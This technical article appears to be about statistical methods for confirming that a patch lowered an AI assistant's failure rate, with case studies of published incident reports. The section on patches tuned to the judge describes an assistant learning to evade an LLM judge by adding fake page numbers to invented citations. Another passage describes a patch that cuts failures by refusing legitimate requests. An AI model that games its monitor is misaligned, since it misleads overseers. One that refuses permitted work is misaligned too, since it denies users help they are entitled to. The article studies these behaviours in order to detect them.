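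The harder test kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. Some of these streams also contained a real decline in quality. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the score changes to the system alone in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. Widening the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10 on HelpSteer2 and to none in the 120 TL;DR streams, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect. When both the judge and the system had changed, the method was designed to report only the judge's change, because an altered judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

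Li also compared the anchor test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first, which Li describes as standard industry practice, was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation with no correction for the repetition. When nothing had changed, it gave false alarms on 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams.

The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM that accumulates departures from an average. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without a change. This kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets, but Page–Hinkley detected the more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of streams. The anchor test detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in 3%. Page–Hinkley detected the stricter prompt in 65% and 100% of streams, so its main weakness was with small changes.

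The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every response, and anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that. A cheaper configuration cost 21% but missed most real declines in quality. These figures cover calls to the judges, not the human labels.

For a patch, the dangerous change is a judge becoming more lenient, the reverse of the change in Li's harder test, because this makes a useless patch look effective. The operator should therefore keep the incident open for a guard window after the main test signals, and close it only if the anchors have triggered no alarm. In Li's streams, detecting the lenient judge typically took about 500 items, so a window of 50 would be too short.

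The anchors also need to include known failures, because a random set of 200 old responses would contain only about two, too few to show whether the judge still recognises them. Ten known failures would usually reveal a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 45%. Detecting a fall in its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.55% would take about 2,450 good responses, so it is easier to have a person read the responses the judge flags.

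### Failures that come to light late

Some failures look like successes at first. A user may learn that the model invented a document only when a colleague tries to find it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that the true outcomes needed to check a deployed medical model are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

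When failures are labeled late, recent requests appear to have fewer failures than they do. Suppose the patch did nothing, but only 40% of failures have been found when the operator scores the requests. The failure rate then appears to be 0.4%, which is below the target. Wald's test would wrongly confirm the patch after about 1,330 requests on average.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when recent cases have not yet been reported to the authorities. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) arrange cases in a table by the date they occurred and the delay before they were reported. Older rows are complete, so they show what share of cases is usually reported within each delay. If 4 cases have been reported for a recent day, and 40% are normally reported by this point, the estimate for that day is 4 / 0.4 = 10. They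 calculate the uncertainty of new estimates from the method's past errors.

This correction assumes that delays stay the same. If the patch makes failures harder to notice, reports will arrive more slowly and the corrected rate will still be too low. It is safer to give every request the same time to fail. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) explains that the usual Bernoulli CUSUM for surgery counts a bad outcome only if it occurs within a fixed number of days. For both versions, the operator could count only failures reported within 14 days of the request and leave newer requests out of the test.

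*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more for outcomes when they evaluate fraud models. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) avoids the wait by using partial follow-up. Its chart for hip replacements compares the failures seen so far with the number expected from how long each patient has had the implant. A recent patient therefore adds a little evidence at once and more as time passes. The chart is designed to detect rises in the failure rate, so an operator would have to reverse it to confirm a drop, and would need to know how soon failures normally come to light.

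### User reports that fade after an announcement

If the operator relies on complaints, the number of reports depends on what share of failures users report as well as on how many failures occur. If users report 10% of failures while the problem is in the news and 5% after the company announces a fix, reports will halve even if the patch did nothing.

Drug regulators are familiar with this problem. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes how French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a muscle disorder, more than doubled after official warnings in 2001, which may reflect greater awareness rather than more harm. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes the Weber effect, in which reports rise soon after a drug reaches the market and then decline. The paper adds that such reports can't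 give a true rate because nobody knows how many people took the drug.

The operator of an AI service knows the number of requests, but not the share of failures that users report. To measure failures without relying on users' willingness to complain, the operator can judge a random sample of responses in the same way before and after the announcement. The operator can also check what share of the failures in that sample users had reported. If that share fell after the announcement, a drop in complaints isn't evidence of fewer failures. A quicker check is to count complaints about a problem the patch didn't touch, since a drop in those at the same time would suggest that users are reporting less of everything.

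### Patches tuned to the judge

A patch may lower the observed rate by making failures harder for the judge to recognise. Suppose the judge tends to flag citations that lack a page number. If developers train the assistant to avoid flags, it may learn to add page numbers to invented documents. The true failure rate stays at 1%, but the judge's sensitivity falls. The anchors would show no change, because the judge scores the old responses as before.

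This can happen without training. Developers who try ten system prompts and ship the one with the fewest flags may have picked the one whose failures the judge is most likely to miss. Testing that prompt on fresh requests removes the part of the apparent gain that came from luck, but the judge will still miss the same kinds of failure. Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge can overstate an update's gain if it shares the biases of the signal used to develop the update.

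How large the effect usually is remains unclear. Zhang and Yang looked for it over six rounds of revision against a judge and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. Each judge call started afresh, so the result doesn't cover systems in which the judge and the model being improved share a context. Six rounds of revision also apply much less pressure than training on thousands of verdicts.

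The basic precaution is to confirm the patch with a different judge from the one used to develop it. A second language model may miss the same failures as the first, so people should also read some of the patched version's responses that the judge passed. If the patch hid failures by halving the judge's sensitivity, about 0.56% of passed responses would contain one. By the rule of three, reading about 540 of them without finding a failure would be good evidence against this. Even if the patch really did halve the failure rate and the judge still catches 90% of failures, the reviewers have about a one in four chance of finding at least one failure among the 540. Finding a single one would therefore be a reason to read more responses, but it wouldn't prove that the patch had lowered the judge's sensitivity.

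## Was it the patch that lowered the rate?

Even with a perfect judge, a signal shows only that the failure rate fell. The rate may have been unusually high by chance before the patch, the requests may have become easier, or some other change may have shipped in the same week.

### Patches that follow a bad week

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a week and averages 10 failures. One week it fails 16 times, so the developers ship a patch. Even if the patch does nothing, we should expect about 10 failures the following week, a fall of 37.5%. About one week in 20 has 16 or more failures by chance, so the next week has a 95% chance of having fewer than 16.

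This is regression to the mean: extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that people can mistake it for the effect of a treatment. It matters here because the operator chose when to patch by looking at the failures. An operator who tracks more kinds of failure will see chance spikes more often. With 20 unrelated kinds that each average 10 failures a week, at least one will reach 16 in about 63% of weeks.

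Road safety studies face the same problem. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* describes British guidelines that put fixed cameras mainly on roads with at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in three years. Some of those roads had high counts by chance and would have improved without a camera. Mistaking such an improvement for an effect of the treatment is less likely in *Installation of speed humps and pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions in Toronto, Canada*, because Toronto chooses streets for speed humps by criteria such as community support and traffic speed, not high collision counts. Likewise, the effect of a patch is easier to judge if it ships on a fixed schedule than if it ships in response to a spike in failures.

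Rerunning only the tasks a model failed can raise its success rate even without a patch. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight more attempts at tasks they had failed. Repeating the original prompt raised the share of tasks the smallest Qwen model solved from 56.6% to 74.9%. Showing the model its failed program and the test output raised the share only to 68.8%, so the feedback made the retries less effective. Without the plain retries for comparison, that gain of 12.2 percentage points could have been credited to the feedback.

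### Leaving the bad week out of the baseline

Suppose an operator takes the baseline from the bad week and records 1.6%, when the true rate is 1%. If Wald's test for a halving of the baseline has no lower threshold, its statistic will drift upward even when the patch is useless. The test is then certain to confirm the patch eventually, after about 2,760 requests on average. Averaging the bad week with three ordinary ones lowers the baseline to 1.15%. With that baseline, the same test has about a 19% chance of confirming a useless patch, instead of 5%.

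The baseline should therefore exclude the bad week that prompted the patch. *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance* (Jones and Steiner, 2012) similarly advises hospitals to update a chart's baseline only with data from periods when nothing was wrong. Excluding the bad week introduces a small bias, because the remaining weeks are those that happened not to reach 16 failures, and they average about 9.6 failures instead of 10. This error is conservative, because a baseline that is slightly too low delays confirmation.

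Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking two baseline measurements, one to select the subjects and another for the analysis. The operator often gets the second one without extra work. If the developers need two weeks to write the patch, the old version's failures in those two weeks didn't affect the decision to write it, so they make a fair baseline. This works only if the operator ships the patch whatever those weeks show, because waiting for another bad week would bring the bias back.

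If the spike was real, leaving it out can hide an improvement. For example, a new fault might have raised the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%. A patch that removed this fault would bring the rate back to 1%, and a test against a baseline of 1% would find no improvement. A test against 1.6% would detect the drop, but it would also detect one if the fault had cleared up by itself. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs to know how the old version would have performed after the patch shipped.

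### When the requests get easier

Suppose 20% of the assistant's requests are hard and fail 4.2% of the time, while the rest are easy and fail 0.2% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 1%. Now suppose the share of hard requests falls to 7.5%, perhaps because a large law firm has gone on holiday.

| | Hard requests | Easy requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 20% of traffic, 4.2% fail | 80% of traffic, 0.2% fail | 1.0% |
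| After, no change in either group | 7.5% of traffic, 4.2% fail | 92.5% of traffic, 0.2% fail | 0.5% |
| After, both groups worse | 7.5% of traffic, 5.0% fail | 92.5% of traffic, 0.25% fail | 0.6% |

In the second row, the patch did nothing, but the overall rate fell exactly to the target. Wald's test would confirm the drop as quickly as if the patch had worked. In the third row, the patch made the assistant worse at both kinds of request, but the overall rate still fell by about 40%.

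The failure itself can change the traffic. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, point out that users who run into failures and don't complain are the first to leave. If the users with hard requests give up on the assistant, its failure rate will fall, even if the patch did nothing.

Ren and Ahn also show that the source of requests can greatly affect the measured failure rate. They studied a live business-analysis agent, SharpInsight, and found that 16.1% of its recorded turns came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts, rather than from real use. Long reports requested through those clicks came from a cache, so only 0.2% of them went unfinished, compared with 7.9% for real requests. If such clicks grew to make up half of all long-report requests, the share left unfinished would fall to about 4% without any change to the agent.

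### Giving each request its own expected risk

The simplest remedy is to compare hard requests with hard requests and easy ones with easy ones. This works for two groups, but splitting the requests into fifty leaves too few failures in each. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) introduced a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which keeps one total for all cases by giving each a score that depends on how likely it was to fail beforehand.

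The chart looks for a change in the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), which for rare failures is nearly the same as a change in the failure rate. If p is a request's expected risk at the old performance and the patch should halve the odds, the scores are:

- success: −ln(1 − p/2)
- failure: ln(1/2) − ln(1 − p/2)

On an easy request, a success adds 0.0010 to the total and a failure subtracts 0.692. On a hard request, a success adds 0.0212 and a failure subtracts 0.672, so a success counts about 21 times as much as it does on an easy request. When the traffic gets easier and the patch does nothing, the total now correctly drifts downward.

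Wald's test can use the same scores. Its 5% limit on false confirmations then holds however the mix of requests changes, because the odds are fair for each request separately. But a real improvement takes longer to confirm on easier traffic, which contains fewer failures to prevent. If the patch halves the odds of failure, the test takes about 2,000 requests on average with the original mix and about 3,900 with the easier one.

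Steiner and colleagues tried their risk-adjusted chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They estimated each patient's risk from the Parsonnet score, a standard measure based on factors such as age and diabetes. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and an ordinary CUSUM signalled in 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues. The risk-adjusted chart did not signal, because it accounted for the trainees' easier cases.

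The trainees' record was also good because a senior surgeon took over when an operation ran into serious difficulty, and the centre then counted the case as the senior surgeon's. A patch can improve a model's record in the same way, by passing difficult requests to a human or a larger model. The operator should count those requests under the version that first received them. Otherwise, the patched version will appear to improve because its count leaves out difficult requests.

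### When the risk model is wrong

Risk adjustment depends on accurate expected risks. A risk model that overstates them makes a useless patch look effective, just as an overestimated baseline does. For CUSUMs, Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan (2019) found in *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* that a poorly fitting risk model can double the rate of false alarms, although it did little harm with some mixes of patients. Sampling error in the baseline data also affects the false alarm rate. Jones and Steiner's charts were meant to average 1,000 patients between false alarms, but with about 50 deaths in the baseline data, the actual average ranged from 564 to 1,420.

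The risk model may also omit a factor that affects the failure rate. The assistant's hard requests might change from long contracts to short ones, and the result would look like an effect of the patch on the chart. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score omits lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, which the surgeon has to judge. A surgeon who rated these risks too high would always seem to do better than expected. For the same reason, developers shouldn't be the ones to rate the difficulty of requests after the patch. A fixed classifier should rate each request without seeing the answer, because otherwise its rating could change when the patch changes the answer's style.

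Even with a correct risk model, a CUSUM's average wait for a false signal changes with the mix of cases. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, set a chart for improvement to average 7,500 patients between false signals at the British centre. The average was 5,902 for the surgeon with the highest-risk patients and 11,523 for the surgeon with the lowest-risk patients. For an artificial high-risk population it was 3,983, so false signals came nearly twice as often as the chart was set to allow.

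Wittenberg recommends either a second chart to monitor the patient mix or a threshold that changes with the mix. Zhang and Woodall's method recalculates this threshold as each patient arrives, which keeps the chance of a false signal constant at each step.

*A Risk-Adjusted Self-Starting Bernoulli CUSUM Control Chart with Dynamic Probability Control Limits* (Aminnayeri and Sogandi, 2016) describes a chart that keeps re-estimating its risk model from the cases it monitors. This helps when there is little earlier data, but it would be risky for checking a patch, because the new failure rate would gradually become part of the baseline. The operator should therefore freeze the risk model before the release.

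### Running both versions at the same time

A concurrent control keeps a randomly assigned share of traffic on the old version, which accounts even for causes that nobody thought to measure. Holidays, easier requests, regression to the mean and a judge who becomes more lenient overall affect both groups alike.

The operator also no longer needs to know the old failure rate. If half the traffic goes to each version and the patch does nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. If the patch halved the failure rate, two thirds of failures will come from the old version. Wald's test can therefore ignore the successes and score only the failures:

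- failure on the old version: ln((2/3) / (1/2)) ≈ +0.288
- failure on the patched version: ln((1/3) / (1/2)) ≈ −0.405

With a threshold of ln 20, the test confirms a halving after about 55 failures on average. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, that takes about 7,300 requests across the two versions, nearly four times as many as a test would need if the old rate were known to be exactly 1%.

This design also prevents a dormant fault from causing a false confirmation. When the fault that is active one day in ten is inactive, neither version fails and the total doesn't change. A week without failures therefore no longer counts as evidence for the patch, though the test can still take a long time. The two versions should run on the same servers, because otherwise a fault on one server could make the version running there look worse.

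Ideally, the operator assigns each user, rather than each request, to a version, because a conversation that switches between versions would carry the old version's mistakes into the new one's context. But failures from the same user aren't independent evidence. Ren and Ahn randomly split SharpInsight's 1,136 users into two halves 4,000 times, with no real difference between the halves. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. When they grouped the data by user and recalibrated the thresholds, the false alarm rate across all seven measures fell to 4.5%.

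The correction makes the test less sensitive. At 80% power, Ren and Ahn's corrected test could detect only a rise of 3.2 percentage points or more in failed turns, from a starting rate of 3.6%. A service of that size would be unlikely to confirm a drop from 1% to 0.5%. For the assistant, scoring only each user's first failure would be a simple way to avoid the dependence, but it would miss a patch that only prevents repeat failures.

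Even with random assignment, the estimate of the patch's effect can be wrong if the patch also affects the control group. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* describes how publicity and warning signs can change driving at junctions without cameras. Similarly, if two versions of an assistant share a cache or a memory, users of the old version might receive some of the patched version's answers, which would make the patch look less effective than it is.

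### Comparing periods instead of users

When an operator can't run two versions at once, the usual alternative is an interrupted time series. The operator measures the failure rate over many periods before and after the patch, fits a trend to the periods before it, and checks whether the rate fell below the projected trend when the patch shipped.

Suppose the monthly failure rate was 1.3%, 1.2%, 1.1% and 1.0% before the patch, then 0.9%, 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.6% afterwards. The average fell by 35%, but the rate was already dropping by 0.1 percentage points a month before the patch and continued at the same pace. A before-and-after comparison would lead us to attribute the fall to the patch, but an interrupted time series would not, because it accounts for the earlier trend.

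The method can't separate the patch's effect from that of anything else that changed on the same date. The Toronto speed hump study acknowledges that other safety measures might have arrived along with the humps. Comparison with a second series that the patch couldn't have affected makes the evidence stronger. If invented citations fell after a citation patch but arithmetic errors stayed the same, easier requests are a less likely explanation for the drop.

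Switching the patch on and off gives better evidence, provided the operator chooses the schedule at random. Suppose the operator draws lots to choose which four of eight days will have the patch on, which can be done in 70 ways. If the patch has no effect, the chance that those four days have the four lowest failure rates is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This holds even if failures come in bursts, because the randomness comes from the schedule. At 1,000 requests a day, the daily failure counts with the patch on and off would often overlap even if the patch worked, so the operator would usually need more days and would compare the total failures with the patch on and off.

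Switching the patch on and off works for a filter or a system prompt, which operators can reverse in seconds. It works less well if the patch has lasting effects, for example if users have learned to phrase their requests differently. It also exposes every user to the old version on days the patch is off, whereas a concurrent control exposes only some of them.

### The cost of leaving some users unprotected

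If the patch works, users in the control group are exposed to failures that the operator could have prevented. The argument for a control group is that nobody yet knows whether the patch works, and a false confirmation would leave all users exposed for much longer. This argument is weaker when the developers have good reason to expect the patch to work, as with a code fix for a fault they understand, and also when a single failure could injure someone.

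A smaller control group reduces the harm but makes the test take longer. The table shows averages for this kind of test when the patch halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Share of traffic on the old version | Total requests | Requests on the old version | Failures the patch would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,300 | 3,700 | 18 |
| 10% | 19,000 | 1,900 | 10 |
| 2% | 86,000 | 1,700 | 9 |

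Reducing the control, the share of traffic left on the old version, from half to a tenth nearly halves the number of preventable failures. Reducing it further barely lowers that number, because the test still requires enough failures on the old version. A control of about 10% seems a reasonable compromise on a busy service if the failures are invented citations, but if they are dangerous medical advice, even ten preventable failures may be too many.

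The operator can run the old version offline so that users don't receive its mistakes. Every user gets the patched version's answer, while the old version answers a copy of the same request that only the judge sees. Because both versions face exactly the same requests, only those on which just one version fails are evidence of which version fails less often. If the patch does nothing, either version is equally likely to be the one that fails on such a request, so the probability that it is the old version five times in a row is 1 in 32.

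If the patch fixed half the failures and changed nothing else, those five would take about 1,000 requests on average. In practice, a model's answers vary from run to run, so each version will sometimes fail where the other succeeds, and the test will need more requests. The offline version also can't hold a real conversation, because the user's next message responds to the live version's answer. If the model is an agent that sends emails or moves money, the offline version needs a simulated environment.

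### When the system changes its own results

A patch can also change which failures the operator sees. Suppose the patch adds a filter that sends doubtful answers to a human editor. The editor corrects them, so nobody learns how many the assistant got wrong, and the answers that still go straight to users are mostly answers to easy questions.

Hospitals have this problem with models that predict which patients are in danger. If a prediction leads doctors to treat a patient and the treatment works, the prediction looks wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that monitoring only the untreated patients gives valid results if the chart compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two further conditions holds. Either doctors' choices give no further information about the outcome once the prediction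 is known, or any bias in those choices stays constant over time.

The method was applied to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the model that stayed fixed, but a version that was repeatedly retrained remained accurate.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared ways of monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to schedule an early follow-up appointment. The study defined three standards for the model:

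1. Its positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average.
2. They are right often enough in each of several chosen groups of patients.
3. Its predicted risks are not overconfident for any group.

The researchers built two CUSUM charts for each standard. One used data in which doctors chose the treatment freely, and the other used data in which the study assigned it partly at random. They compared these six charts with a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment. In all twelve simulated settings, the patients' risk rose suddenly after the 500th patient.

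The naive chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but only because follow-up appointments had already made the model look less accurate before anything went wrong. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the charts that allowed for treatment, those for the third standard were consistently the most likely to detect the change.

Random assignment gave more patients a follow-up appointment than doctors did when they chose freely. This sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment and slowed it when the change affected patients without one. For this model, the researchers considered the third standard with ordinary hospital data a reasonable choice. That conclusion depends on having recorded everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which the data can't confirm.

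The assistant's operator has an easier task than a hospital, because a judge can score the draft answers before the editor changes them. The operator can then measure the assistant's own failure rate from the drafts and the whole service's failure rate from the answers users receive. A filter can halve the service's rate without changing the assistant's, so the operator should decide beforehand which rate the patch is meant to lower.

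### Failures that move elsewhere

A patch may cause the drop and still make the service worse. Suppose, as before, that the assistant invents documents only when users ask for sources, which happens in one request in ten, and that 10% of those requests fail. A patch that makes it refuse a random half of the requests for sources would cut invented documents from 1% of all requests to 0.5%. Every test described so far could confirm this drop, including one with a randomised control. But the assistant would refuse 5% of all requests, which is ten refusals for each invented document it avoids.

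Dividing the failures by the number of source requests the model answered would expose this patch, because 10% of those answers would still contain an invented document. It would miss a patch that makes the model refuse the riskiest requests, because a smaller share of the remaining answers would contain one. The operator therefore needs a second chart to track refusals of legitimate requests.

Tests of repaired code use a similar pair of measures. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) checks whether a repair breaks any test the program used to pass and whether the overall pass rate falls. Only the first check catches a repair that makes three failing tests pass but breaks two others, because the overall pass rate still rises. Prompt changes carry the same risk, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) tests which part of a seemingly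 general improvement changes the results on particular tasks.

The second chart can be a Wald test for a rise in refusals, started at the patch. Suppose the assistant used to refuse 2% of legitimate requests and the operator would not accept 3%. With a threshold of ln 20, the test would detect a rate of 3% after about 1,400 requests on average. If it raises no alarm, that isn't evidence that refusals stayed low, especially if the main test finishes early.

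It is safer to make the operator show that the refusal rate is still acceptable. The null hypothesis is then that the assistant refuses at least 3% of legitimate requests, and the test needs about 1,540 legitimate requests on average if the true rate is still 2%. The operator closes the incident only when both this test and the main one have signalled. Each test can keep its own 5% error limit, because a patch that falls short on either failures or refusals has at most a 5% chance of passing both tests.

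Ren and Ahn propose a broader version for agents, in which a new release must show no significant decline on any component and no violations of certain fixed rules. They report the components separately instead of combining them into one score, so a large gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

The second measure also needs to be chosen carefully. In SharpInsight's records, 79.1% of users came back within a week after a failure, compared with 60.4% after a success, apparently because many returned to retry the same request. When Ren and Ahn excluded these repeated requests, the rates were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator who used the raw return rate for the second chart could have mistaken a rise in failures for growing loyalty.

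## What do real AI systems and repairs show?

To test whether a patch worked, an operator needs a defined failure, its rate before the patch and a count of failures afterwards. Companies that repair deployed AI systems usually publish only the cause of the problem and the date of the fix. Two incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are unusually well documented, but Anthropic published no post-fix failure rate for either.

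### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's incident report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), gives these details:

- From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.
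- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Engineers rolled it back on 2 September.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Engineers rolled the code back on 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model and on 12 September for Opus 3.

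The percentages are shares of requests that went to the wrong server, not failure rates. Many of those requests may still have received good answers.

This greatly affects how easily a test could confirm the repair. Suppose 1% of correctly routed requests failed and 6% of misrouted ones did. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would be 1.04%. Detecting a fall from 1.04% to 1% would take about 780,000 requests from each period, with the same error rates as in Kaur's fixed-sample calculation. Comparing misrouted requests with correctly routed ones would take only about 200 of each, but engineers would first have to suspect the routing.

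Once engineers know the cause, they can confirm this repair by using server logs to check where each request went, without judging any answers. The incident report gives the misrouted share before the fix but not after it. It also says that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and that later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server. Any test of answer quality would therefore have to group requests by user.

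The stray characters would have been the easiest failure to count, because a program can find Thai characters in a reply to an English question and will rarely flag a good answer by mistake. Anthropic added this kind of check to its deployment process.

The fix for the compiler bug was much harder to confirm. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there anyway. That was a sensible precaution, but no test could confirm a drop in the failure rate without a measurement from before the rollback. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic's published test for the bug printed its outputs without checking them.

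Anthropic gave several reasons for the slow detection. The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

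Anthropic announced the repairs in stages on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September, it declared two issues resolved and said of each that "a fix has been rolled out". On 12 September, it added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. Ten minutes later, it announced mitigations for every cause and wrote, "We do not see any ongoing issues at this time." It closed the incident on 17 September.

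The status page describes the first bug as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. It gives no other rates and doesn't explain how Anthropic looked for remaining problems. If the company relied on the evaluations that had missed the bugs for weeks, finding no problems was weak evidence. Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems, but it published no results from them.

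The correction about Opus 3 also shows why testers should list the models a confirmed repair covers. The fix announced on 9 September may have worked on Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and a test on their traffic could have confirmed it while Opus 3 was still running the faulty code.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used it and which features they used. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions.

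Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Published measure of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | None |
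| System prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The second change contained a bug. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn too, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The code had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

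Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. At first, its staff did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in evaluations. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

Anthropic's evidence of repair consists of the three causes, the dates of the reversals and a statement that it had resolved all the issues by 20 April. It gives no failure rate before or after any of the reversals. The 3% drop measures the harm done by the prompt, not the recovery after its removal, and Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation contained. If the success rate fell from 60% to 57%, for example, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,300 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks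 could reduce that number. Anthropic found the drop after trying a broader set of evaluations, which made a chance result more likely, although scores on the same evaluation fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The causes are still strong evidence. Engineers can leave a session idle for an hour, resume it and check whether the software keeps the reasoning. This test confirms that this fault is fixed far faster than waiting for complaints to fall, but it doesn't show how often Claude Code still failed after 20 April, or how much of the decline came from these three changes.

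It would have been hard to isolate the effect of one repair with a sequential test on all Claude Code traffic, because other changes came within days of it. A test starting with the first reversal on 7 April would have included three days of the deleted-reasoning fault, and one starting on 10 April would have had only six days before the harmful prompt shipped. That prompt shipped alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so a comparison of late April with February would also have measured the change of model. An operator could avoid some of these problems by testing the deleted-reasoning fix only on sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, because the fault occurred only in those sessions.

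Complaints would have been an unreliable measure of failures after the announcement. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which may have made users less likely to complain even if the product had not improved. The cancellations could also have lowered the failure rate if the people who left had the hardest tasks.

Anthropic promised to evaluate every system prompt change more broadly and to add waiting periods and gradual rollouts. These measures should catch harmful changes sooner, and a gradual rollout can also provide a concurrent control if the company assigns users at random.

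### Small repairs at Airbnb

Airbnb repairs some language-model faults on the same day it finds them. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes the company's "micro adapters", each a small set of extra weights that corrects one bug without changing the rest of the model. Each takes under an hour to train on a single graphics processor. Before release, an adapter must cause no regression in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check the system's least certain outputs. Airbnb then releases it to a small part of its traffic and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong.

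Such small improvements are hard to measure. Airbnb found that its language-model judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements were typically 1% to 3%. The reference answers were even less stable. About three-quarters of them changed when a model regenerated them from identical inputs.

Airbnb stores every reference answer and every judge's score. If two versions of the model give the same answer, both receive the stored score, so random disagreement between judging runs can't create a difference between their scores. This helps a lot because more than half of the answers from competing versions were identical.

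But storing a score doesn't make it correct. When the two versions give different answers, the judge still scores each new answer once, and if it makes a random mistake, every rerun of the evaluation will repeat it. Saberidokht rejects majority voting among repeated judgements because it converges on the judge's usual opinion, not on the truth. This is a fair objection to using voting to correct bias, but repeated judging does reduce random error, and storing a single score does not.

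Airbnb also warns that repairs can interfere with one another. An operator who confirmed one patch last month therefore shouldn't assume the result still holds after several more. Airbnb combines adapters that respond to overlapping inputs, retrains the model when too many adapters accumulate, and removes those no longer used. Before each release, it runs a small set of representative inputs, including cases from past incidents, through the whole production system.

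The account gives no failure rate before or after any repair. Automatic rollback doesn't show whether a patch lowered that rate, because it responds to signs of harm, and a patch that did nothing would produce none.

### Confirming what a judge was built to find

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes how the same judge can find a fault and check its repair. In its example, a judge flags recommendations likely to damage users' trust, and the number flagged should drop after a fix ships. The example is hypothetical and has no figures, but a sequential test needs this kind of count.

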